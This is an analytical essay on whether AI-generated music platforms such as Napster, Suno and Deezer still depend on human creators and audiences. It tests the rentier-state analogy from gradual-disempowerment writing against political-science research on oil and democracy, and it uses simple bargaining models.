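# Creators, audiences and the rentier analogy: whom an AI-supplied cultural platform still needs

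## Two ways a cultural platform depends on people

A cultural platform is a company, such as Spotify or YouTube, that chooses and delivers music, video, text or other cultural works to an audience and earns money from doing so. Platforms have always relied on two groups. Creators make the works, with or without AI tools. The audience watches, listens or reads, and brings in revenue by paying or by giving attention that advertisers buy. Generative AI, software that produces songs, pictures or prose on request, now lets a company run a platform with hardly any of these creators. Some researchers who study the risks of AI fear that culture, like the economy and the state, will serve people less well as it depends on them less. They base part of their case on a comparison with oil-rich governments, which can neglect taxpayers because their revenue comes from oil. Whether that comparison fits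 a platform depends a good deal on which of the two groups the platform no longer needs.

The music service Napster has come about as close as any real company to dropping creators. Hypebot reported that in early January 2026, subscribers opened the app to a message saying Napster was no longer a streaming service. They could no longer access years of playlists. Later that month, the company released a new app with no record-label catalogue. Napster's press release (2026) described music, podcasts and sleep sounds that come entirely from AI models and users' prompts. People still pay for it. Napster's App Store page offers 100 free credits to spend on making songs or talking to AI characters, and sells a subscription.

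Record labels and their artists have plainly lost influence over Napster. A label could once threaten to pull its recordings from the service, but the new app has none to pull. Sony Music is still suing, but over $9.2 million in royalties that it says the old service never paid. Napster's chief executive, John Acunto, told Rolling Stone that he did not think the future of music involved the labels anymore: "I just think they're dead" (the interview also ran as Rolling Stone India's *Napster Is Doing AI Music Now* (2026)).

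It is harder to tell how much power listeners have. They can stop paying by cancelling, but the old subscribers could do that too, and they still lost their playlists. Rolling Stone India called the old service "user-scarce", which may explain this, since a company with few paying customers loses little by offending them.

Suno, a service that turns a written description into a finished song, is better evidence than Napster that people will pay for an AI-supplied cultural platform. Music In Africa's headline gives its figures: *Suno reports two million paid subscribers, $300m in annual revenue*. Napster does not prove that the public wants such a platform. Tom's Guide's *Napster is back* left open whether the app would appeal to a mainstream audience, and the App Store page now leads with AI "experts" on money, careers and wellbeing, with songs further down.

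### The argument from human participation

The fear that services like these will stop answering to people is part of a broader argument made by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They observe that large social systems are "fairly aligned" with people, meaning that they broadly produce what people want, though not completely or always. Two things keep them that way. One is that people act deliberately when they vote, choose what to buy, boycott and strike. The other is that the systems run on human labour and thought, so those in charge have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing, whether or not anyone votes for it. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the second influence is larger, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

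If AI takes over the labour and the thought, both influences weaken together. A strike puts little pressure on an employer who can use machines instead. Firms and governments that hand work to machines outcompete those that hold back, so this can happen without anyone planning it or any AI system seizing power. The systems "might drift" from what people want, but this isn't certain. Needing people less removes one reason to treat them well, and it takes a further argument to show that the remaining reasons are too weak.

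For culture, Kulveit and colleagues base that further argument on evolution. They treat songs, recipes, customs and ideologies as variants that compete to be copied. Until now every variant has needed human hosts, which gave people some protection. Variants that helped their hosts tended to spread with them, and variants that badly harmed a community tended to disappear when that community lost out to others. Both effects depend much less on who created a variant than on who takes it up and passes it on, and on a platform those people are mostly the audience.

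The paper describes a shift to machine-dominated culture in which AI could displace human thought in "both the production and consumption of cultural artifacts". Its milder scenario is mainly about production. AI systems make most entertainment and teaching material, "albeit still oriented toward human consumption", while human creators keep to niche markets or direct the machines. Consumption also begins to change, as creators cater to a growing share of AI consumers. In the extreme scenario, culture operates mainly for and between AI systems. The paper does not present the milder outcome as safe, because people would be far less able to steer where culture goes. Still, a society could stay in the milder scenario for a long time, with machines writing nearly everything and people choosing what to read.

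Their account of the economy makes the same division. People matter to the economy as buyers, whose spending is around 70% of US GDP, and as workers, whose pay is around 60%. The two roles are distinct, although the authors expect the loss of wages to weaken people's position as buyers too.

The comparison with oil states comes from the paper's section on government. A rentier state lives mainly on income from outside its own society, such as oil sales, and little on taxing its people. Kulveit and colleagues use it to illustrate how a government can grow more independent of its citizens, and they return to it when they consider states that live on AI profits. They do not apply it to culture, and extending it to a streaming service needs some care. A citizen who works also pays tax on the wage, so when machines take the work, the tax tends to go too. On a streaming service, though, the person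 who makes a song and the person who pays to hear it are usually different people.

Critics also call platforms "rentiers" in another sense, meaning that, like landlords, they collect fees because they own something other people have to use. That criticism is about how a platform takes money from creators and audiences, while the comparison with a rentier state is about whether it needs them. A company could be a rentier in the critics' sense and still depend heavily on both groups.

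### Creator-independence and audience-independence

A platform is creator-independent if it could keep its revenue without human creators, and audience-independent if it could keep its revenue without human audiences. Because both definitions depend on what would happen if the group left, a platform's catalogue is not enough to show whether it meets them. A service might keep carrying human songs on principle even though its customers would hardly miss them, or it might fill up with machine-made songs that nobody plays.

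The streaming service Tidal seems to need both creators and audiences. Landymore (2026), in *Tidal Bans AI Music, Moves to Delete 29 Million Slop Songs*, reported that Tidal will bar fully AI-generated music from 9 December. Such tracks had made up more than 43% of submissions over the previous 90 days. Robert Andersen, who runs Tidal for its parent company Block, said that 96% of AI-generated songs get no plays. That suggests subscribers come for human musicians, but Andersen was defending the ban when he gave the figure, and it is hard to interpret without the same figure for new songs by unknown human musicians.

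Napster's January app needs only an audience, and Endel, a German company that sells endless background sound for sleep or concentration, needs little more. Its software adjusts the sound to the time of day, the weather and the listener's heart rate. Musicology Now's *Welcome to the Sound Wellness Revolution* gives the price as $14.99 a month and quotes the company's claim of a million monthly users. Endel is a clearer example of a paying audience than Napster because its listeners do not compose or prompt anything. Unlike Napster's app, though, Endel still needs a small number of creators. Human sound designers supply the material that its software turns into an unlimited amount of music, and musicians such as Grimes and James Blake have designed soundscapes for it.

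Businesses that need creators but no audience are harder to find. The closest are firms that gather human writing to train AI models. In 2023 Quartz found the data companies Scale AI and Remotasks offering people work writing short stories on assigned topics. More recently, the recruitment firm Mercor, in a job advertisement titled *Writing Expert*, offered published novelists, journalists and essayists $75 to $100 an hour on behalf of AI laboratories. The work was mostly judging and improving text that a model had already written. Nobody has to read the results for pleasure. But these firms are not platforms in the sense used here, and the laboratories that pay them sell their models to the public, so the firms still depend indirectly on a human audience of a kind.

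The remaining possibility is that machines make works for machines. Fraud on the French streaming service Deezer is a crude example. According to TechCentral.ie's *Music streaming platform Deezer sees tidal wave of AI-created uploads* (2026), Deezer was receiving almost 75,000 AI-made tracks a day in April, 44% of all new music on the service. These tracks drew only 1–2% of streams, and Deezer identified 85% of those streams as fraudulent. It withholds royalties on the fraudulent streams it detects. By July more than half of new uploads were AI-made, according to the headline of Paste Magazine's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated*. In the fraudulent cases, software makes the song and no genuine listener plays it. But Deezer still depends on human customers for its income, and so would the fraudsters if they succeeded, because the royalties they seek come from what those customers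 pay.

| | Needs a human audience | Could do without a human audience |
|---|---|---|
| **Needs human creators** | Tidal, with a ban on fully AI-generated songs and a paying public | A firm gathering human writing to train models, as with the work that Mercor advertises |
| **Could do without human creators** | Napster's app of January 2026; Endel comes close | Machine-made songs with fake listeners, as in the fraud on Deezer (which still draws on human subscribers' money) |

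Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder future, which belongs in the lower left of the table, and an extreme one, which belongs in the lower right. Nearly all the current evidence about platforms concerns a move down the left column.

An app does not always show how far down the company has moved. In September 2026 Suno released a new set of models, v6, and retired its older ones. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026) reported that the company trained v6 partly on data licensed from Warner, BMG and Believe. A subscriber who asks for a country song about a road trip gets one that no person performed, but the model that generated it learned from music performed by people. Suno still depends on creators if its next model will need new human music, but if what it has already licensed is enough, it may depend only on the owners of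 old recordings, who are often not the people who made them.

### One person in both groups

Suno also blurs the line between the two groups. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Suno's Mikey Shulman*, the company's co-founder and chief executive said that on any given day 90% of its users create something, mostly for enjoyment and not to take the song elsewhere. He compared this to cooking at home when a restaurant would serve a better meal. "Creator" and "audience" are therefore best understood as roles, and one person can fill both within a minute.

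That person can still withhold different things in each role. Shulman mentioned two songs he had made with his five-year-old and conceded that 99.999% of the planet would have no interest in hearing them. If the maker of such a song leaves Suno, the company is no worse off without the song, but it loses a subscription and therefore a member of its audience. It may also lose the useful work that users do while thinking of themselves as customers. Suno generates two versions of every song, and Music Business Worldwide reports that the company uses signals about which one the user preferred to learn what people enjoy. Shulman said the company could not have developed its techniques without preference data on that scale.

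### Dependence, leverage and responsiveness

A constituency is a group whose cooperation a platform needs, so that the platform would lose something if the group withdrew. The group's leverage is how much the platform would lose after turning to its best alternative. Suppose a hypothetical music service earns $100 million a year, and that if every human musician left, it could fill the gap with AI songs and still earn $90 million. The musicians' leverage is then $10 million, no matter how much of the current listening is to their work. Better AI songs would reduce that leverage further, even if no musicians left.

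Responsiveness is the degree to which a platform changes its conduct when a group wants it to. Leverage can produce it, but only if members of the group notice what the platform is doing, care enough to leave over it, and leave in large numbers, since one listener can withhold only one subscription. Responsiveness can also arise without any threat or bargaining. When Suno's users pick the better of two versions, the company adjusts its models to their choices because that makes a product more people want to buy.

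The same users have had less success elsewhere. Suno capped subscribers' monthly song downloads in the months after it settled a copyright suit with Warner. The timing suggests that the cap was a concession to the record companies. If so, a firm with two million paying customers restricted them to satisfy the owners of recordings that its app does not play.

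## Which dependence the rentier analogy requires

The theory of the rentier state grew out of the Arab oil boom of the 1970s. "Rent" here means income from owning something scarce, such as land or a mine, with little work or risk. In *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, Beblawi (1987) asked how a government changes when rent pays for nearly everything it does, and set out four conditions for calling a state a rentier. A platform with an AI-made catalogue can easily meet the condition about labour. It has more trouble meeting the condition about where the money comes from, which is the one that would free it from its audience.

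### Beblawi's four conditions

1. Rent predominates. Every economy contains some rent, so Beblawi treats the threshold as a matter of judgement.
2. The rent comes from outside the country.
3. Only a few people help to generate it. The rest distribute it or spend it.
4. The government is its main recipient.

The Arab oil states met all four. Oil brought in more than 90% of their budget revenue, and the money went straight from foreign buyers to the government. No more than 2 to 3% of the labour force worked in producing and distributing the oil wealth, though oil added 60 to 80% to GDP.

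Beblawi thought this changed politics, because people who fund a government tend to want a say in how it spends the money, and these governments collected virtually no taxes. Their citizens were "far less demanding" about political participation, and the national budget became a plan for handing out benefits. In Kuwait in the early 1950s, Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim had the government buy land from notable families at prices hardly related to market value, which gave those families an interest in the new state. Giacomo Luciani, Beblawi's co-editor on the 1987 book containing the essay, made a related distinction between production states, which live on what their own societies produce, and allocation states, which mostly share out income from elsewhere.

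Beblawi stresses that rent from inside the country, however large, can't sustain a rentier economy by itself, because it only moves income from one part of society to another. A landlord who lives on tenants' payments is a rentier, but the tenants have to earn the money first by producing something. Rent from abroad can support a whole economy that produces little else.

Suppose a country's state oil company employs 2% of the workforce and sells all its fuel at home, at a large mark-up. The government doesn't need most citizens to work in oil, but it needs them to earn a living somewhere and spend part of it on fuel. If they become too poor to buy fuel, the government runs short of money. So although hardly any of its citizens work in oil, the country isn't a rentier state by Beblawi's definition.

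### Freedom from labour and freedom from money

The conditions therefore describe two kinds of freedom. Because few people generate the rent, the government doesn't need most people's labour. Because outsiders pay it, the government doesn't need their money either. (The other two conditions settle whether the rent is large enough to matter and whether the government gets hold of it.)

A government can be free from needing its people's labour but still need their money, or the reverse. The hypothetical fuel monopoly frees its government only from needing their labour. Beblawi's example of the reverse is tourism. Foreigners pay for the beaches and the climate, but if most of the population helps earn that income, the country isn't a rentier state. An oil exporter has both freedoms, so it's easy to talk about "independence from the people" without saying which kind is meant.

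Creator-independence means needing little labour. Endel needs only a few sound designers, much as an oil state can export oil with a small fraction of its workforce. But needing few creators doesn't determine where a platform's revenue comes from, and Endel's comes from its listeners.

The meaning of "outside" is less obvious for a company, which has no territory. The national border was a good marker for Beblawi because money from inside it ultimately had to come from people the government ruled. AI could weaken that link even for states, since an industry run by machines might earn money at home without needing much of the population. The relevant test seems to be whether the income comes from the group whose influence is in question. On that reading, the analogy can apply to a platform, but whether it does depends on which group is treated as the citizens.

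### Creators as the citizens

If the platform is the government, AI-made works are its oil, and creators are the citizens, then the audience corresponds to the foreign buyers.

Most of the conditions now hold. Few people generate the income, since a small staff and a model have replaced thousands of musicians. The company receives the income, which comes from outside because most listeners are not among the platform's creators.

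It is more doubtful that the income is rent. Oil earns rent because few countries have it. If any company can buy or build a good music model, competition will push down the price of machine-made songs, and platforms will earn only an ordinary return on running a service. A platform earns rent only if it owns something that rivals lack, such as a better model, exclusive licences or a trusted brand. But creators can lose their leverage whether or not the platform earns rent, because even a platform with thin margins doesn't need musicians it can replace.

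If creators are the citizens, the analogy predicts that they will lose pay and influence, because the platform no longer gains much by paying royalties that keep people in the profession or by giving in when they threaten to leave. It might still buy some of them off, as Kuwait did with its notable families, if they could make trouble in another way, such as by suing.

Audiences fare rather well in this comparison. As a customer, a foreign refinery can insist on a certain grade of crude, negotiate the price or buy from another country. It has much less reason to care how the exporting government treats its own population, and would have to care a great deal to give up cheap oil for that reason. Listeners on an AI-supplied platform would be in a similar position. They could get songs they like at a price they accept, and most would probably not leave over what had happened to the musicians.

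Beblawi describes a similar courtship of people who bring in money. Where rent reaches private hands before it reaches the state, Arab governments offered tax exemptions and other incentives to migrant workers sending wages home, to foreign banks and to the tourist trade. They were willing to "appeal and not to impose". A platform can't make anyone subscribe, so it has a similar reason to court potential subscribers.

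Casting creators as citizens may also overstate the standing they ever had. A closer match could be the expatriates who did much of the productive work in the Gulf. Beblawi writes that they lived comfortably by the standards of their home countries but remained outside political life, and that restrictions on them grew as oil wealth increased in the 1970s. Nationals, whose labour the state needed less, got the free services and government jobs. The expatriates' work earned them a wage but no political influence. Many musicians on a streaming service would recognise that arrangement. If AI replaces them, they will lose their income from the service but little influence over it, since they never had much.

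### The audience as the citizens

The audience can also be the citizens in the analogy. This is natural in one respect, because the audience lives with the platform's decisions about what to recommend and remove. Subscriptions and advertising income are then the taxes, and AI-made works are still the oil.

The platform doesn't need the audience's labour to fill its catalogue, but it hardly did before. The analogy fails because nearly all the platform's income still comes from the people cast as its citizens. In Beblawi's terms, this income is internal rent at most, like that of a country that sells its fuel at home.

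An AI catalogue makes it cheaper for a platform to produce what it was already selling, so it isn't much like oil, which gives a government a new source of income. A closer comparison would be a government that acquires machines to build its roads. It can dismiss the road crews and may have money to spare, but it still has to collect taxes to run the machines.

| In the oil state | With creators as the citizens | With the audience as the citizens |
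|---|---|---|
| Government | Platform | Platform |
| Oil | AI-made works | AI-made works |
| Citizens | Creators | Audience |
| Foreign buyers | Audience | Nobody, unless someone else pays |
| Can it do without the citizens' labour? | Yes | Yes |
| Can it do without the citizens' money? | Yes | No |

If the audience corresponds to the citizens in the analogy, the theory predicts no rentier-style neglect while the audience supplies the revenue. It would predict neglect if other income grew large enough to replace what the audience brings in. That could happen gradually. Beblawi called Egypt a semi-rentier state when he estimated that oil, remittances, foreign aid, canal fees and tourism made up about 45% of its GDP.

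This doesn't prove that an audience-funded platform will be responsive. Unlike taxpayers, subscribers can stop paying, but it isn't clear whether this gives them more power or only makes them quicker to leave. The theory's narrower claim is that relying on outside money removes one pressure to answer to people, and that an audience-funded platform still faces that pressure to some extent.

If the rentier analogy is to show that culture will stop serving the public, the audience must correspond to the citizens. Most of the public never uploads a song or a story, and culture affects them as listeners, readers and viewers. The argument can shift between two meanings of "people". AI frees platforms from needing people; oil freed governments from needing people, and those governments could neglect them; so platforms will be free to neglect people. In the first step "people" means creators, but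 in the conclusion it has to mean everybody else. The argument works for either group only if the platform has stopped needing that group.

Creators may protect audiences, since a novelist or songwriter can refuse to make something manipulative, so losing creators could leave audiences exposed. Kulveit and colleagues argue something similar about states, where soldiers and officials can refuse an order and machines might not. This worry is reasonable, but it is separate from the rentier argument because it would apply even if the audience paid for everything. It also depends on how often creators refuse things for the audience's sake when they have careers to protect.

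### Drago and Laine's intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays, is the most direct attempt to extend the oil comparison to companies. Its title plays on the "resource curse", the finding that countries rich in natural resources often serve their citizens badly. It argues that states and companies with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work, will lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people, because those people will no longer be the source of their wealth.

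*The Intelligence Curse* argues that powerful organisations care about people for two reasons. People bring in a return, usually through taxes or profits, and they can affect whether those in charge stay in charge. Its example for states is schools and roads, which make citizens more productive and so raise tax revenue. For companies, it cites Silicon Valley, where firms offered high salaries, free meals and a laundry service. The laundry service didn't bring in much revenue, but it helped keep engineers from joining a competitor.

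In their main example about firms, Drago and Laine treat people as workers. They discuss people as customers later and more briefly. Once companies have replaced their staff, they might rely on people as consumers "for a short time", until most businesses that sell to the public fade away because the public has no money. In their argument, then, people stop mattering as customers because they no longer earn wages as workers.

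Drago and Laine ask who would then buy anything. Oil states have foreign buyers. In an AGI economy, Drago and Laine expect AI companies to sell to other companies and to governments, which would use the technology to replace their own workers. Land, energy, computing power and robots would stay valuable because they help powerful organisations and rich individuals get what they want, such as security or a colony on Mars. Drago and Laine think a large share of trade could eventually take place between such buyers, without any human consumers.

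This argument from labour to money is coherent for a whole economy but much weaker for a single platform. When a streaming service replaces its musicians, they lose income, but they are a small part of its audience. A nurse who subscribes still has her salary. Subscribers in general would lose the means to pay only if AI also replaced most other workers, including nurses, and no government or investment income made up the difference. The streaming service can't cause that by changing its own catalogue.

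Even if listeners did run out of money, a music service would go out of business rather than become free to ignore them. Drago and Laine expect this to happen to most companies that serve the public. A cultural platform whose audience could no longer pay would survive only if it found someone else who would.

Kulveit and colleagues point out that if a government redistributes AI wealth to its citizens, they come to depend on the government, and it depends less on them. But the citizens would still have money to spend on music. Beblawi describes Gulf trading families who grew rich as local agents for foreign car makers, in countries where much of the money came from oil. The governments could do without their citizens' taxes, but the car dealers still needed customers. People can therefore lose nearly all their leverage over the state and still have some over the businesses they buy from,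 such as a shop or a streaming service.

The analogy is imperfect for states too. Drago and Laine expect governments to live increasingly on corporate taxes, which made up 11.5% of average state revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022. They compare this with oil's share of government revenue, about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. But a tax on a domestic company is domestic income. If the company sells to the public, the government still needs a public that can buy things, so Beblawi's requirement that the money come from outside isn't met. It is met only in the later stage, when AI companies mostly trade with one another and with the state.

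Drago and Laine also accept that rent doesn't fully determine how a government behaves. They cite a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of two autocracies with broadly similar resource wealth per person. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 by 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers spend on welfare when they fear revolt. If they're right, a group that is no longer valuable as a source of revenue has to rely on whatever other threats it can make. Citizens may be able to overthrow a government, but listeners can threaten a platform with little except leaving, so it matters more to them that leaving still costs the company money.

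### Whether oil income has this effect

All this assumes that the theory is right about oil. There is fairly good evidence that oil wealth helps authoritarian governments survive, but weaker evidence that it does so because they don't need to tax.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross ran one of the first careful statistical tests of that question. He used data from 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and scored each government from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic. He then checked whether fuel exports as a share of GDP predicted the score five years later, after allowing for income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership, the country's earlier score and worldwide changes from year to year.

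A rise of one standard deviation in oil reliance, a typical amount of variation between observations, went with a fall of about half a point in the democracy score. A state as reliant on oil exports as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995 would lose 1.5 points. The pattern wasn't confined to the Middle East, although the estimated effect shrank by about 60% when Ross allowed for other distinctive features of the Arabian Peninsula.

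Exports of food and other farm goods had no such antidemocratic effect. This fits Beblawi's conditions, since farm exports bring in foreign money, as oil does, but employ many more people. It can't show that labour explains the difference, because farm exports also differ from oil in other ways. They usually generate little rent, and the proceeds go to private sellers rather than the state.

Ross also tested the revenue mechanism more directly by adding to his model the share of government revenue that came from taxes on goods, services, income, profits and capital gains. States that relied more on these taxes tended to be more democratic, and including the measure reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%. So lower taxation may account for part of oil's effect, but apparently not most of it. The link between taxes and democracy quickly lost statistical significance when Ross measured taxes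 two or three years before the democracy score instead of one, which suggests that if people react to a tax rise, they do so soon.

Some specialists on the region doubted the mechanism altogether. Ross quotes John Waterbury, who found little evidence in the Middle East that taxation had led people to demand that governments account for how they used the money. Heavy taxes had caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but not pressure for democracy.

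Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo raised a broader challenge in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They objected that studies like Ross's mostly compared different countries over a few decades. Saudi Arabia and Portugal differ in many ways besides oil, and some lasting feature of a country's history could explain both its dependence on oil and its form of government. Haber and Menaldo assembled data going back to 1800 and compared each country with itself over time, so that its permanent features could not explain the result. They found no general tendency for resource wealth to make countries less democratic. Ross had himself reported in a footnote that when he used a method that removes the effect of each country's fixed characteristics, only income and the country's earlier democracy score remained significant.

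Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied using Haber and Menaldo's own data. They agreed that there was no strong evidence of a curse from 1800 to the 1970s. But until 1918 no country produced $100 worth of oil per person, and in 1949 only four did. When they allowed oil's effect to change around 1980, they found that it strongly hindered democratisation afterwards, even after controlling for each country's permanent features. Oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate between 1940 and 1980, but after 1980 the other countries did so at more than twice the oil producers' rate.

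Their explanation is relevant to Beblawi's requirement that the government receive the rent. Before the 1970s, a few international companies kept most of the profit from oil in developing countries. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced better contracts, and began to receive the money. In both periods, foreigners bought much of the oil and producing it presumably took few workers, but the government's income changed. This suggests that needing few workers did little for rulers by itself, and that they benefited once they had the money.

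This before-and-after comparison isn't conclusive. Oil prices also rose sharply in the 1970s, and many countries without oil became democratic in the following decades for other reasons. A government with more money can also spend it on patronage or soldiers, so the change in income doesn't show that lower taxes were the cause. I would still give this comparison more weight than the contrast with farm exports, because the resource stays the same.

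Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviewed the debate after hundreds more studies had appeared. Several analyses with better data had found the link between oil and authoritarian rule even after controlling for countries' fixed characteristics. A meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies also found that oil had a robust negative effect on democracy. High oil income over a long period made a difference, but short-term rises seemed to make little. Ross suggests that rulers may need years of steady income to build the institutions that distribute it.

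The review is more cautious about why this happens. Ross reports some statistical support across countries for the idea that oil lets rulers tax less and spend more, but calls the correlations "somewhat fragile", perhaps because governments hide or misreport their revenues. Local surveys and a field experiment also support the tax mechanism. One rival explanation is that oil may make holding office so valuable that rulers fight harder to keep it, which would have little to do with whether citizens pay taxes.

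The effect is also clearest for governments that were already authoritarian. Studies disagree about whether oil weakens established democracies, and some find that it makes them more stable. Local studies in democracies such as Brazil, India and the United States find that windfalls help elected officials stay in office longer, which could mean that voters are satisfied or that competition is weaker. Norway was a working democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil, and it remained one. If platforms follow the same pattern, outside money would do most to protect a company that already ignores its audience, and there is less reason to expect it to make a responsive company unresponsive.

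## What creators supply and how much of it AI can replace

If creators are the citizens in the rentier analogy, they lose influence as the platform finds substitutes for what they supply. Besides songs, a well-known singer brings fans to a service, has a life that those fans follow, may own old recordings that people still want, and makes music that a model can learn from. AI replaces some of these contributions much better than others.

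### What a creator brings

Of the things creators supply, AI is best at replacing the works themselves. By mid-2026 Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, and most listeners can't reliably tell such tracks from human-made ones. Some of this output displaces no one. Suno's chief executive, for example, made songs with his five-year-old that he probably wouldn't have hired a musician to write. *Why Slop Matters* (Kommers, Duede and colleagues, 2026) argues that people collectively want more content than humans can supply, and that AI "slop", or superficially competent material made in bulk, fills the gap.

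A following is harder to generate. By August 2026, more than 99% of the artists Spotify's listeners actively searched for had a badge from Spotify confirming that their profiles belonged to real people. AI acts do sometimes attract large audiences. The Velvet Sundown, an AI project that posed as a human band, drew millions of streams within weeks in the summer of 2025. But its songs had also appeared in Spotify's personalised playlists and in outside playlists with hundreds of thousands of followers, according to Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists*. The Velvet Sundown may therefore have got much of its audience from the platform, rather than bringing one to it as a star does.

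AI can imitate a human identity, but the imitation works only while listeners believe it. Many people seem to accept AI as a tool but object when it does most of the creative work. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in eight countries for Deezer. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reported that 45% found it acceptable for a favourite artist to use AI to produce, mix or master tracks, while 54% found it unacceptable for that artist to create a full track with little human involvement.

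AI also cannot replace a back catalogue, because someone who wants the song from their wedding wants that particular recording. Napster has shown that a company can launch without any old recordings, but it hasn't shown that many people will prefer such a service. The bargaining power that comes from a back catalogue often belongs to a record label rather than the musician.

It is least clear how much AI can replace creators as a source of training material. Suno's licences show that human recordings were still worth paying for in 2026, but they don't show whether future models will need new recordings.

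### A bargaining model

A simple model shows how substitution affects creators' pay. Let V be the platform's profit before it pays creators, A the profit it could make with AI supply alone, and C what the creators could earn elsewhere. If the two sides make a deal, they have V to share. If they don't, the platform gets A and the creators get C. The deal is therefore worth V − A − C more than having no deal, and the model assumes that the two sides split this gain equally. Creators receive

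C + (V − A − C)/2

Suppose V is 100 and C is 10.

| Profit with AI alone (A) | Gain from a deal | Creators receive | Platform keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 55 | 45 |
| 60 | 30 | 25 | 75 |
| 90 | 0 | 10 | 90 |

When A reaches 90, creators get only what they could earn elsewhere, and above 90 the platform does better without them. This happens even if the platform never carries an AI song.

The equal split is an assumption. If creators could claim only a fifth of the gain, they would receive 28, 16 and 10. The model also treats creators as one party, which suits a large label better than a lone musician. Even before AI, a little-known singer had almost no leverage, because a platform that lost one could turn to others.

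AI can also raise V, since musicians use it too. If better tools raised V to 120 while A rose from 0 to 60, creators would get 35 instead of 25. But AI can lower C if the film studios and advertisers who might have hired the same musicians use it instead. With A at 60, if C fell from 10 to 0, creators' pay would fall from 25 to 20.

In this model, creators who license music for training receive a fee now but earn less from the platform later, because the licence improves the AI that can replace them. If the licence raised A from 60 to 80, creators' pay from the platform would fall from 25 to 15, so they would need a fee of at least 10 to be no worse off. A single label may still gain by selling a licence, because it collects its own fee while the loss is spread across all creators.

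A depends on audiences as much as on technology. An AI catalogue that costs almost nothing is worth little if subscribers leave when they learn that AI made it. Suppose an all-AI service would earn 90 if listeners didn't know who had made the songs, but only 60 if it labelled them and some listeners left. The label would raise creators' pay from 10 to 25 with no change in their work. Audience taste can protect creators in this way only if listeners who dislike AI music stop paying for it, because otherwise A doesn't fall.

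A also depends on what alternatives listeners have. It is low if one service drops human musicians while its rivals keep them, because anyone who misses the musicians can switch. It is higher for each service if they all drop musicians at once, because a disappointed listener has nowhere better to go.

*Flattening Supply Chains* (Ali, Immorlica and colleagues, 2025) studies a different threat to creators, which is that listeners will use AI to make their own content. In the model, one creator sells to N identical consumers (C in the paper's notation), each of whom pays a fixed fee, α. The creator pays the production cost once, however many people listen. A consumer who makes their own content pays no fee but bears the whole production cost. The creator and consumers can use the same AI tools.

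To keep its audience, the creator has to offer a work good enough to cover the fee and still match what consumers could get by themselves. As AI becomes cheaper, consumers can make better things at home, so the creator has to raise quality too, while its income stays at αN. Let ν be the cost of production as a fraction of the cost by hand. If cost rises with the square of quality, the creator survives only while

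ν(α + 1/(4ν))² ≤ αN

With a fee of 1 and ten consumers, AI drives the creator out once production with AI costs less than about 1/150 as much as production by hand. With 100 consumers the threshold is about 1/1,600, because a larger audience spreads the cost further. Production costs include human effort as well as computing, so free computing would not be enough to drive the creator out if a good song still took someone a week.

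Before that point, AI helps the creator, whose profit first rises as costs fall and then declines. A creator can also fail at the other extreme, where production costs more than the fee covers. The result depends heavily on the fee being fixed. Ali and colleagues find that the creator can survive at every level of technology if the fee can rise with quality, but not too steeply.

The two models differ on who benefits when creators lose. In the bargaining model, the platform keeps the money it no longer pays them. In Ali and colleagues' model, consumers leave the creator and stop paying the fee, which could also hurt a streaming service. Suno is better placed because it sells the AI tool. Neither model accounts for listeners who want a song because a particular person sang it, except by lowering A. Ali and colleagues also leave out the sense of community people get from hearing the same work,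 which would help creators keep an audience.

### Uploads and listening

Deezer provides the most detailed public record of how much AI music is uploaded to a streaming service and how much of it people play. Its software detects tracks made entirely with generators such as Suno and Udio, and generally leaves AI-assisted work untagged. The figures for November 2025 come from Deezer (2025), those for January 2026 from Deezer (2026), those for April from Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) and those for June from Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026).

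| | AI tracks a day | Share of new uploads | AI share of all streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | about 10% | not given |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | about 0.5% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | up to 3% |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 1–3% |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | 1–3% |

In October, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) repeated the June figures. Up to 85% of streams on AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% across the whole catalogue. If the rate had been 85% all year, genuine plays of AI music would have been between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams. The true share is probably higher, because 85% was the peak monthly rate.

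Deezer hardly lets its listeners come across AI music, because it removes every AI track it detects from its recommendations and editorial playlists. It gives that as the reason AI's share of listening is so small, so the small share doesn't show that AI can't win an audience. Comparing it with AI's large share of uploads is also uneven, because uploads include only new music, while streams cover everything on the service, including decades of hits. Here too, the matching figure for new songs by unknown humans is missing.

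AI's share of listening has grown somewhere between twofold and sixfold since late 2025, while daily uploads have not quite doubled. Some of the growth in listening may be fraudulent.

AI music has fared similarly on Spotify. *An Empirical Analysis of AI Slop in Music Streaming* (Wu, Passananti and colleagues, 2026) found that 93% of AI music on the service received few plays, if any, and that Spotify rarely recommended it. The paper describes AI musicians as releasing large volumes across several genres in the hope of a hit. An uploader with that strategy doesn't need most tracks to succeed, so a high failure rate is weak evidence of whether the occasional hit could compete with human work. The researchers also generated their own tracks and found it surprisingly easy to release them through 11 independent distributors.

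### Whether listeners can tell

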